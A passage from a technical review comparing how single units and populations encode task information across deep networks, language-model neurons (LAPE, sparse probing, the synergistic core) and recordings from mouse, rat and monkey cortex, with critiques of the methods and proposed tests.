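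Each unit takes a range of values across people rather than detecting one person, so Parde and colleagues call the units separators of identity. They also found that performance did not depend on which units they sampled. By contrast, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, identified a subset of identity-selective units in another face network and concluded from manipulating the network that these units were important for recognition.

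Sampling and ablation are most useful together. The table applies both to the earlier examples of 256-unit layers that encode left or right. The percentages assume that a decoder adjusts its weights to the units that remain.

| Code | All units | Without the 16 most informative | With 16 random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 very good detector | 99% | 50% | 53% |
| 16 moderate detectors | 99% | 50% | 67% |
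| 256 weak, independent units | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| 256 copies of a very good detector | 99% | 99% | 99% |

If the VAM's late layers use a distributed code for target direction, they should resemble the third row. Removing the best units would hardly affect performance, but a small random sample of units would perform much worse than the whole layer. If these layers have only lost duplicate detectors, removing the few that remain should make performance collapse.

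Jaffe and colleagues report no ablation and no decoding from subsets of units. A new decoder would show only where the information is available, so researchers should also ablate units inside the network with its weights unchanged. For example, they could silence the layer 6 channels most informative about left-pointing targets and compare the loss of accuracy with that from silencing random channels in the same layer.

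### Subspace alignment and congruency effects

Jaffe and colleagues did test whether properties of the VAM's activity predict its behaviour. They expected models that retained more information about the flankers to be more easily distracted by them. Across the 75 models, they correlated two measures from each layer, the accuracy of a flanker decoder and the average single-unit information about flanker direction, with the congruency effects on response time and accuracy. The only significant positive correlation was in layer 3, where models with more single-unit flanker information had a larger congruency effect on accuracy. This was one of 28 tests (seven layers, two measures and two effects), so it could be a chance result.

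They then examined how the codes for target and flanker direction lie relative to each other. Each of the four target classifiers has a decoding vector, the list of weights it assigns to the units. Together, these four vectors define the target subspace, and the vectors of the flanker classifiers define the flanker subspace. Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces line up:

1. Take one direction from each subspace so that the angle between them is as small as possible.
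2. Take another direction from each, perpendicular to those already taken from the same subspace, again with the smallest possible angle.
3. Continue until there are four angles, θ₁ to θ₄.

Subspace alignment is the average of their cosines:

alignment = (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂ + cos θ₃ + cos θ₄) / 4

The alignment is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are completely perpendicular. The floor and a wall of a room are two-dimensional, so there are two angles between them. The line where they meet gives an angle of 0 degrees and the remaining pair of directions gives 90 degrees, so their alignment is 0.5.

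Alignment fell after layer 3. From layer 4 through the fully connected layer, models with higher alignment had larger congruency effects on accuracy. That range comes from the paper's text, but the statistical note lists layers 3 to 7. Alignment did not predict the congruency effect on response time in any layer. The task-optimised models fit this pattern, with lower alignment from layer 3 onwards and no congruency effect on accuracy.

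Jaffe and colleagues attribute the result to interference. If the subspaces overlap, part of the flanker signal lies along axes that are decoded as target direction at the output. This raises the drift rate for the flankers' direction and causes errors. A model can retain plenty of flanker information without making such errors if that information lies along other axes.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. Some correlation near the output is also expected, because flankers must affect the drift rates of a VAM fitted to an easily distracted person, and their influence has to pass through the last layers. The correlation in layer 4 is more informative because several processing stages follow that layer.

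The result does not show that the late-layer code is distributed. The alignment between the target and flanker subspaces stays the same if both rotate together. It is 0 if some units detect only targets and others only flankers, and it is still 0 after a rotation that makes every unit respond to both. Average single-unit information could also fail to predict errors whether the code is specialised or distributed, because it does not account for how strongly each unit affects the output.

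Removing the part of the flanker signal that lies in the target subspace of layer 5 should reduce errors on incongruent trials if that overlap causes them. Silencing the few channels with the largest weights in both sets of decoders would show whether the overlap depends on particular units. If it is spread over the layer, silencing those channels should reduce errors little more than silencing the same number of randomly chosen channels.

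## Language models: selective neurons and joint codes by depth

Most language models are transformers, which pass information between layers differently from the VAM. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*). Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The "neurons" in most studies are the units of the feed-forward network.

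In a transformer, information can bypass a layer's neurons through the residual stream. In the VAM, by contrast, layer 6 receives only what passes through the channels of layer 5. Even if the neurons in a transformer's middle layer carried no information about a text's language, a later layer could still get it from the residual stream. So if selective neurons become rare in the middle layers while a decoder of the residual stream stays accurate, the neurons in those layers have not necessarily switched to a joint code.

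### Language activation probability entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score for finding neurons that respond mainly to one or two languages. For each neuron, they calculate the share of tokens in language k for which its activation is above zero, p_k. They then divide these shares by their sum and take the entropy of the result:

p′_k = p_k / Σ p_k

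LAPE = −Σ p′_k log p′_k

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low if a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages and highest if the neuron is equally active in all of them. The table shows four invented neurons and four languages with equal amounts of text. The last column is the mutual information between the language and whether the neuron is active.

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | LAPE (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
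|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.19 | 0.002 |
| C | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.58 | 0.81 |
| D | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.00 | 0 |

Neurons A and B have the same LAPE because the score depends only on the ratios between the shares, but B is almost always inactive, so observing it gives very little information. Tang and colleagues exclude such neurons with a second condition. Besides being among the 1 per cent with the lowest LAPE, a neuron must have an activation probability above a set threshold for at least one language. The threshold was 0.515 in the largest model they tested.

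Neuron C is as informative as a perfect detector of French, but its LAPE is close to that of an ordinary neuron, so the method would probably reject it. In Jaffe and colleagues' terms, LAPE finds selective (+) units and tends to miss selective (−) ones. The share of selective (−) units grew in the VAM's late layers, so a LAPE count there could have fallen even if single units had remained equally informative.

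*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) also warns that LAPE results depend heavily on the thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) also requires one language to be dominant.

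Tang and colleagues applied LAPE to LLaMA-2 70B, which has 80 layers and 2.29 million neurons, using Wikipedia text in seven languages. They found about 23,000 language-specific neurons. Layer 2 had roughly 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the number then rose gradually to more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers.

The model depends on these neurons. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the model's answers in each language from 1 to 10. Silencing the Chinese-specific neurons lowered the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while silencing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. However, the neurons are only partly specific to one language. Silencing the French ones lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50 and the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29.

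Tang and colleagues sought to explain the shortage in the middle layers by comparing the model's activity for translations of the same text. The activity was most similar across translations in the middle layers, which suggests that these layers work mainly with meaning and that the last layers turn it back into words of a particular language. But the residual streams must still carry information about the language through the middle layers, since the last layers have no other source for it.

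### Other variables and other scores

Four studies looked at how other kinds of neuron are distributed across layers. Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026), in *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, applied LAPE to grammatical case in ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, searched for neurons that respond to statements about one of five personality traits. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, scored neurons by how consistently they contribute to a layer's output on code or mathematics tasks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) looked for neurons with similar activity in separately trained models, without choosing a variable in advance.

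| Study | Model | Neurons | Profile over depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basirat and colleagues | ParsBERT, 12 layers | specific to one grammatical case | few in layer 1, a sharp peak in layer 2, far fewer in the middle, most in layer 12 |
| Harada and Hamada | Llama 3 8B, 32 layers | the 1,000 most selective for each trait | two bands, in layers 6–11 and 16–19 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | high scores on code or mathematics | sparser in the middle layers, with scores rising overall towards the output |
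| *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* | Pythia models of several sizes | matched with neurons in another model family | no single profile across sizes |

The counts in ParsBERT look most like the VAM's profile. They peak early, fall, and rise again in the last layer. Basirat and colleagues also measured how much information about case a classifier could extract from each whole layer, as a fraction of the variable's entropy. For English, French and Japanese, this fraction rose sharply after layer 1 and reached 0.9 to 1.0 in the upper layers. It did not dip when the number of case-specific neurons fell. The researchers warn that a layer with few case-specific neurons may still carry the information in shared neurons.

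The parallel is weaker than it looks. The instrumental case, which marks the means by which something is done, accounts for most of the selected neurons and for the peaks in layers 2 and 12. Russian and Turkish have this case, but the whole-layer measure showed almost no recoverable information about case in either language. The neurons selected for the instrumental case may therefore respond to Russian or Turkish words in general.

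The units also differ, because Basirat and colleagues scored the 768 numbers in each layer's output for a token rather than the neurons of the feed-forward network. No activation function acts on these numbers one by one, so, as Gurnee and colleagues note, there is little reason to expect variables to align with individual numbers.

Harada and Hamada ranked the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire by each neuron's activity and gave the neuron a high score if the statements about one trait ranked highest. A linear decoder of the residual stream identified the trait accurately from about a fifth of the way through the model to the last layer. Selective neurons were concentrated in two bands of layers, but decoding stayed accurate between the bands and after the second. This could be simply because the residual stream preserved what earlier layers had added to it.

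With about 12 statements per trait and several hundred thousand neurons, some neurons will also score well by chance. Interventions give better evidence that the selected neurons matter as a group. Harada and Hamada set large groups of these neurons to extreme values, which changed the decoder's answer to the chosen trait in more than 80 per cent of cases for some traits. The effect on the model's own generated answers was weaker and often extended to other traits.

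The RACE score does not measure information. A neuron j with activation a_j adds a_j w_j to the residual stream, where w_j is its list of output weights. Wang and colleagues measure how far this contribution points in the direction d of the layer's total feed-forward output, with d scaled to length 1:

e_j = a_j (w_j · d)

They then averaged e_j over many tokens and subtracted a margin for uncertainty. For any one token, the e_j values of all neurons add up to the length of the total output, so scores tend to rise with depth if later layers produce larger outputs. Wang and colleagues concluded that the scores are not comparable across layers and ranked neurons only within each layer. The profile was the same for code and mathematics, so it probably reflects something general about the model.

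The study of matched neurons makes any common profile less likely. It divided each model's depth into 12 equal bins and found matched neurons in many of the bins. In Pythia-6.9B they were concentrated in the early layers, but other sizes had different distributions. The study used this analysis only to check that its matches did not all come from one part of the network.

### Counting neurons and averaging information

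These profiles count only the neurons beyond a cut-off, whereas the VAM's profile averages information over every active unit, so one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, of which ten carry 0.5 bits each about a variable and the rest carry 0.001 bits each. With a cut-off of 0.1 bits, the count is 10 and the average is about 0.006 bits. If every neuron in the next layer carries 0.02 bits, the count falls to zero while the average more than triples.

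Selecting a fixed quota of neurons from the whole model, such as the lowest 1 per cent or the top 1,000, also makes each layer's count depend on all the others. The middle layers of LLaMA-2 70B might have as many moderately selective neurons as the last layers and still contribute few to the total, because layer 2 has so many highly selective ones.

Researchers could avoid both problems by computing each neuron's mutual information with the language, averaging these values across the layer, and decoding the language from the same neurons instead of the residual stream.

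### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues asked how many neurons a classifier needs to detect a feature. They used sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier on at most k neurons from one layer. In one version, they train a classifier on many neurons, keep the neurons with the largest weights, and retrain, reducing k each time. They tested k from 256 down to 1 on more than 100 features, including the language of a text and a word's part of speech, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

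They found small joint codes in the early layers. They tested 21 word pairs, such as "social security", that mean something different from the two words apart. Many early neurons responded to one of these pairs but not to its separate words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination observed, because the unrelated phrases mostly differed from neuron to neuron. This is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The pattern of input weights suggested that superposition is much more common in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

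In the middle layers, a single neuron was often enough to identify a feature of the text. Some neurons were active almost only on French text or Go code. In the smallest model, silencing one French neuron raised the prediction error on French by an average of 8 per cent, with little effect on other text. In the largest model, silencing a single neuron raised the error by only 0.2 per cent, possibly because other neurons there carry similar information.

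Joint codes come first here and dedicated neurons later, the reverse of the shift that Jaffe and colleagues inferred for the VAM. This also seems to conflict with the finding that language-specific neurons are rarest in the middle of LLaMA-2 70B. The two findings can both be true, because sparse probing identifies the best neuron in a layer, while LAPE counts how many pass a cut-off. A middle layer with 100 language-specific neurons can still contain a good French detector. In addition, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over a whole passage, which favours neurons that follow the general context, whereas LAPE scores activity token by token and can also pick up neurons that respond to particular French words.

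Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons, but parts of speech hardly changed. A feature can also become harder to read from one neuron as a model grows. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and words capitalised for emphasis.

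A probe that fails with one neuron and succeeds with three does not prove superposition. The feature "living female soccer player" might need three fully specialised neurons, one that responds to living people, one to women and one to soccer. Sparse probing can also miss neurons that duplicate the ones it has already chosen.

Later work supports the claim that one neuron can be enough to pick out a specific kind of input. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports a neuron in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B that picked out JavaScript from code in six programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of selected code that is JavaScript with the share of JavaScript code that is selected, and its maximum is 1.) Another neuron in the same layer scored only 0.09, although its strongest responses were also to JavaScript, so a neuron's strongest responses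 alone are a poor guide to its selectivity.

The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained unselective. Other researchers have moved away from neurons as the basic unit. For example, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* also applies LAPE to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that represent a layer's activity using a larger set of rarely active features.

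### The synergistic core

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, reported a depth profile for joint information, that is, for synergy and redundancy between attention heads. They calculated it in five steps:

1. They gave a model prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to imagining a future under water, and had it generate 100 tokens for each.
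2. At every token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector, which gave one number per head and token.
3. For every pair of heads, they took the information that the two current values carry about the two values at the next token, I(X¹ₜ, X²ₜ; X¹ₜ₊₁, X²ₜ₊₁), and split it into 16 parts. They kept the part that is synergistic at both times and the part that is redundant at both times.
4. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.
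5. They averaged the result over the heads in each layer.

The curve was an inverted U, with synergy dominant in the middle layers and redundancy dominant near the input and output. It appeared in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. DeepSeek V2 Lite had the same pattern when the researchers analysed its experts, which are alternative sub-networks within a layer, instead of its heads.

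Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues examined Pythia-1B at different stages of training to find out whether the pattern comes from the architecture. The profile looked random at the earliest stages, and the inverted U emerged gradually during training.

The calculation measures only how well the lengths of heads' output vectors predict their lengths one token later. It contains no task variable, so the curve doesn't show that the middle layers use a distributed code for the task. For example, two heads that both produced longer output vectors at the end of every sentence would share information about each other's future even if neither affected the model's answer. The method would also miss a head that signalled the answer perfectly through the direction of its output while the length stayed constant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using the length is a simplification and that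 they did not analyse the feed-forward networks.

Using ranks adds another ambiguity. A head scores highly if its rank for synergy exceeds its rank for redundancy, so the middle layers could stand out because their heads share little information rather than because their synergy is unusually strong. The researchers also rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1, so its height does not show how large the difference is.

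The ablations link the score to behaviour. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads, or experts in DeepSeek, one after another and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved from those of the intact model. In all four models tested, switching off the most synergistic components first changed the predictions more than switching them off in random order. They also added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25 per cent of heads. This reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than disturbing random heads did, while disturbing the most redundant heads reduced it least.

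These comparisons do not separate the effects of synergy and depth. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the randomly chosen heads come from the whole model, so the middle layers might be more important for some other reason. Amjad and colleagues found that analysing several layers together can even reverse the relation between a neuron's information and its importance. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would remove this problem.

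In an October 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas present the synergistic core as a main example of how to study emergence in AI. (Rosas also co-wrote the January study.) They say that the result reflects synergy between pairs of heads, not larger groups, and that such claims depend on the choice of parts, target, timescale and definition of redundancy. But they also call the core "causally necessary" for capabilities that require integration, a stronger claim than the ablations support.

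Riedl and Rosas's criterion for emergence requires synergistic information about "task-relevant outcomes". This is stricter than the January analysis, where the target was the heads' own future activity. That target fits another test they describe, which covers only whether a system could support emergent behaviour.

The two papers also differ on how the study defined redundancy. The January paper's formula takes the smaller of the two heads' contributions for each outcome and then averages, while Riedl and Rosas write that the study averaged each head's contributions first and then took the smaller average. The second definition never gives a lower value than the first and often gives a higher one, so the inverted U should be recalculated with both definitions.

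A closer test of the VAM's proposed code would still use pairs of heads but replace their future activity with a task variable, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. It would also need to use the heads' full output vectors, because the vectors' lengths alone may not encode the answer.

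## Single neurons and populations along the cortical hierarchy

Jaffe and colleagues compared the shift they inferred in the VAM to one along the cortical hierarchy, from neurons that respond to a single feature to neurons with mixed selectivity. The parallel holds only if the average neuron also becomes less informative about a variable while the variable remains easy to decode from the population. Most recordings measure only part of this pattern, and some cover only one area.

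### Prefrontal cortex without single-cell selectivity

In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both objects and their order. The first was one of four objects and the second was one of the remaining three. A recognition or recall test followed, so there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

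A decoder's peak accuracy was close to 100 per cent for the first object, the second object and the type of test. Rigotti and colleagues then removed single-cell selectivity for one of these variables at a time. To remove selectivity for the type of test, they added noise to each neuron's responses until its average activity was the same for recognition and recall, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. The decoder could still identify the type of test above chance, and its accuracy improved as the monkey had more to remember and as the decoder used more neurons.

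A neuron that responds to combinations of object and test can carry information about the test even if its average firing rate is the same in both tests. For example, it might fire 10 spikes per second for object A in recall and object B in recognition, but 2 for object B in recall and object A in recognition. Its average is 6 in both tests, but anyone who knows the object can infer the test from the neuron's firing rate.

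This is a more extreme distributed code than the one proposed for the VAM. A linear decoder's average output is the weighted sum of the neurons' averages. If no neuron's average differs between the tests, the decoder's average cannot differ either, so no weighted sum can separate the tests completely. A highly accurate decoder would have to do more than compute a weighted sum, such as first identify the whole combination. The same reasoning applies to a decoder that chooses the highest of four linear scores, as Jaffe and colleagues' does. Its high accuracy therefore shows that at least some units in the VAM's late layers still respond differently, on average, to the four target directions.

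Rigotti and colleagues also estimated dimensionality by counting how many ways of dividing the conditions into two groups a linear classifier could learn. If it can learn N_c of them, the dimensionality is

d = log₂ N_c

With 24 conditions, the maximum is 2²⁴, or about 17 million divisions. The count approached this maximum as the population grew, with neurons beyond the 237 recorded ones resampled from the data. Simulated neurons that each encoded only one variable gave fewer than 8 dimensions, or at most 256 divisions.

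The dimensionality dropped on trials where the monkeys recalled the objects incorrectly. Rigotti and colleagues ruled out differences in firing rate, response variability and the number of trials as explanations. The result links high dimensionality to correct performance but does not show that the drop caused the errors. The study covers only one area, so it cannot show whether mixed selectivity increases along the hierarchy.

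### A test for specialised groups in mouse cortex

Posani, Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison across areas in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, a 2024 preprint of a study that *Nature* published in 2026. They analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to move a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen. The stimulus appeared on one side in 80 per cent of trials, and the favoured side changed between blocks.

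The researchers asked whether the neurons in a region fall into distinct groups with similar responses, which they call a categorical code. In the preprint, the test has five steps:

1. A regression model predicts each neuron's activity from eight variables: the block, the stimulus side and contrast, the mouse's choice, its outcome, wheel movement, whisking and licking. This gives each neuron a list of eight selectivity values, which places it as a point in an eight-dimensional space.
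2. The k-means algorithm divides the points into k clusters.
3. A silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. For one neuron it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other neurons in its cluster and b is the corresponding distance to the nearest other cluster. The researchers choose the k that gives the highest average score.
4. They draw the same number of artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same mean and covariance as the data, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
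5. They calculate how many standard deviations the real score lies above the average artificial score.

The artificial neurons are needed because k-means divides any cloud of points into clusters, even one without distinct groups. In one prefrontal area, the algorithm found a cluster of neurons related to whisking and another related to stimulus side and choice. But the clusters' silhouette score was no higher than that of a single cloud with the same overall shape.

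Only the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary somatosensory cortex passed the test. The score fell from sensory to cognitive areas, and its rank correlation with a region's position in the hierarchy was −0.63. Co-senior author Stefano Fusi calls specialised neurons "the exceptions" in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*.

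This trend supports Jaffe and colleagues' comparison, but a group of similar neurons need not specialise in one variable. One cluster in the primary visual area combined stimulus side, contrast and choice. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that found clear clusters in rat frontal cortex, so groups can occur in frontal areas too. Every task variable could be decoded from each of those clusters.

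Losing the groups need not make the average neuron less informative either. Suppose half the neurons in one area respond only to stimulus side and half only to whisking, while neurons in the next area mix the two in all proportions. Stimulus side could account for half of the average neuron's variance in both areas, though only the first has distinct groups. Posani and colleagues' score therefore measures a different property from the VAM's information profile.

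A negative result also depends on how many neurons the test includes. Kaufman and colleagues warn that such tests quickly lose statistical power as the number of dimensions grows. When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from regions that had not passed the test individually, they found groups across the whole cortex. They took this as evidence that the test is sensitive, but the pooled sample was also much larger than any single region's.

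### Dimensionality and separability

To measure dimensionality, Posani and colleagues combined four two-valued variables (stimulus side, contrast, block and whisking) into 16 conditions. They averaged each neuron's activity within each condition and calculated the participation ratio of the 16 resulting points. The ratio rose along the hierarchy, with a rank correlation of 0.75, and was lower in areas with more distinct groups.

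They derived a formula for the highest ratio to expect if the groups' average responses are otherwise random:

PR_max = M k(1 + σ²)² / [1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²]

Here M is the number of conditions, k is the number of groups and σ is the spread of neurons within a group relative to the spread between groups. With 16 conditions and three groups of identical neurons, the maximum dimensionality is 48/20 = 2.4. If neurons vary as much within groups as between them, σ is 1 and the maximum rises to 192/29 = 6.6. Diverse responses within groups can thus raise the dimensionality considerably without adding groups.

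Posani and colleagues also measured shattering dimensionality, the fraction of ways to divide the conditions into two equal groups that a linear decoder can learn. They counted a division as learned if the decoder was right at least 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The fraction was above about 0.9 in almost every region, with no difference between sensory and cognitive areas.

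However, the researchers first merged any conditions that a decoder could not distinguish. This left only 5 conditions in one somatosensory area and all 16 in a motor area, with the number rising along the hierarchy. High separability everywhere therefore means that each region can flexibly separate the conditions it encodes, not that every region retains every variable.

### Object information in rat visual cortex

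In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, Tafazoli and colleagues measured single-neuron information and population decoding in the same four areas of the rat brain. They recorded 771 units in the primary visual area (V1) and three areas beyond it (LM, LI and LL) while showing anaesthetised rats ten objects at different positions, sizes and orientations, for a total of 380 views.

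From V1 to LL, neurons carried much less information about how much light fell on the part of the scene they covered. But both single neurons and populations became substantially better at distinguishing objects across changes of view. This differs from the VAM's pattern for target direction in layers 5 and 6 and is closer to VGG-16's profile for image category.

Muratore and colleagues later estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activity in these recordings. It rose from V1 through LM to a peak in LI, then fell in LL to a level still above V1, forming a hunchback along the hierarchy. The areas ranked in the same order for every number of neurons tested. The fall from LI to LL is based on only two areas, but it shows that dimension can follow a hunchback even when single neurons become more informative about object identity overall.

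The rats were not performing a task, so they did not have to report object identity. Some units were clusters of several neurons that the researchers could not separate, although they repeated several analyses with only well-isolated neurons.

### Lower dimensionality in monkey frontal cortex

A study in monkeys found the opposite gradient of dimensionality from the one in mice. According to Medical Xpress' *As brain extracts meaning from vision, study tracks progression of processing* (2018), Brincat, Siegel and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in six cortical areas while monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of dots, depending on a shape shown at the start of each trial. The monkeys looked left for green or upward motion and right for red or downward motion.

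Activity in sensory areas followed the details of the stimulus, whereas activity in prefrontal cortex mainly reflected its category. Dimensionality fell from sensory to intermediate to frontal areas. This fits the view of Barrett and Miller (2026) that the cortex compresses sensory signals into lower-dimensional ones.

Earl Miller worked on both this study and the 2013 prefrontal one, which found nearly maximal dimensionality. He suggested that prefrontal neurons can take on whatever dimensionality a goal requires. The monkeys had to distinguish 24 combinations in the 2013 memory task, but could reduce many stimuli to two categories in this study's judgement task.

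### Learning and redundancy in area V4

Learning a task can also make single neurons more informative. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) trained two monkeys to distinguish horizontal from vertical patterns and, separately, one diagonal orientation from the other. They recorded neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, over weeks of training.

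They measured linear Fisher information, which for two stimuli is proportional to the square of d′ for the best linear decoder. They calculated it once from the real responses and once after shuffling the trials separately for each neuron, which removes correlations between neurons:

redundancy = I_shuffled − I_real

In the earlier example of 256 units, each with a d′ of 0.3, both quantities are 256 × 0.3² ≈ 23 in units of squared d′ if the units are independent, so the redundancy is zero. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the real value falls to about 0.9 and the redundancy is about 22.

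Redundancy was near zero at first and increased in all four combinations of monkey and task. It increased because individual neurons became more informative and increasingly shared the same information, not because the recorded population lost information. By the end of training, about half of the average neuron's information was redundant.

Redundancy did not consistently increase when the monkeys viewed the patterns passively, so Liu and colleagues attribute it to feedback from decision-making areas, which spreads information about the expected stimulus among sensory neurons. The VAM has no feedback, so it could not develop redundancy in this way. Liu and colleagues also compared stages of training in one area rather than different areas, so their result does not contradict a fall in single-unit information with depth. But it does show that improving at a task need not make a code less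 redundant or its neurons less informative.

### How the results can be reconciled

The results in the table vary with the measure and the areas compared. *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception*, a human brain-imaging study in the table, estimated how many dimensions were needed to describe the similarities between responses to 33 images.

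| Recordings | Measure | From sensory to higher areas |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex (Posani and colleagues) | distinctness of groups of neurons | falls |
| Mouse cortex (Posani and colleagues) | participation ratio of 16 condition averages | rises |
| Rat visual cortex (Tafazoli and colleagues) | object information in single neurons and populations | both rise |
| Rat visual cortex (Muratore and colleagues) | intrinsic dimension of activity for 380 views | rises, then falls |
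| Monkey cortex (Brincat and colleagues) | dimensionality during categorisation | falls |
| Human cortex (imaging) | dimensions needed for 33 images | rises |

The choice of conditions alone can reverse a gradient. Suppose a sensory area distinguishes eight colours, while a frontal area distinguishes only two colour categories. Eight points can span up to seven dimensions and two points only one, so dimensionality falls from the sensory to the frontal area. With the 16 conditions from the mouse study, a sensory area that encoded only the side and contrast of the stimulus would merge them into four points, which span at most three dimensions. If the frontal area encodes all four variables in combination, its 16 points can span up to 15 dimensions, so dimensionality rises.

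The measures also differ, because the participation ratio depends on the whole set of points, while the intrinsic dimension in the rat study depends only on neighbouring points. Kaufman and colleagues point out that neurons that add up their responses to several variables typically produce as many dimensions as there are variables. Four two-valued variables can therefore give a participation ratio of 4 even if no neuron responds to a particular combination of values, and even if every neuron responds to only one variable.

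Task difficulty may also affect specialisation. Posani and colleagues note that their mice were trained on a single, relatively simple task, and that artificial recurrent networks sometimes need specialised groups of units only for complex tasks. Fusi told The Transmitter, in *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, real-world situations.

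### How far the comparison extends to the VAM

Miller's suggestion fits the finding that the participation ratio rises more in the VAM, which has to reproduce effects of layout and position, than in the task-optimised models, which need only the target direction. It also fits the drop just before the output in both kinds of model, since dimensionality also fell in frontal cortex when monkeys had to choose between two categories.

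A rise may still have different causes in the brain and the network. Higher cortical areas receive signals about movement, expectations and previous trials that do not come from the current stimulus. This new information can increase the number of distinguishable conditions along the hierarchy. Each layer of the VAM receives only the previous layer's output, so a rise in its participation ratio must come from rearranging information already present.

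Kaufman and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of mixed selectivity also helps interpret the VAM. A decoder trained on one layout should work on another if neurons add up separate responses to the target and the layout, but this transfer is harder if they respond only to particular combinations of the two. In the VAM, transfer to new layouts and positions improved with depth, which suggests that much of the target signal adds to the other signals. The activity could still be high-dimensional if the units combined flankers, layout and position in more complicated ways.

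None of these recordings shows the average neuron's information about a task variable falling from one area to the next while population decoding stays stable. Researchers could test for this directly in the mouse recordings, which are public. They could calculate each neuron's normalised information about the stimulus side, average it within each region, and decode the side from equal numbers of neurons per region. They would need to do this separately for each block, because the block alone predicts the side in 80 per cent of trials.
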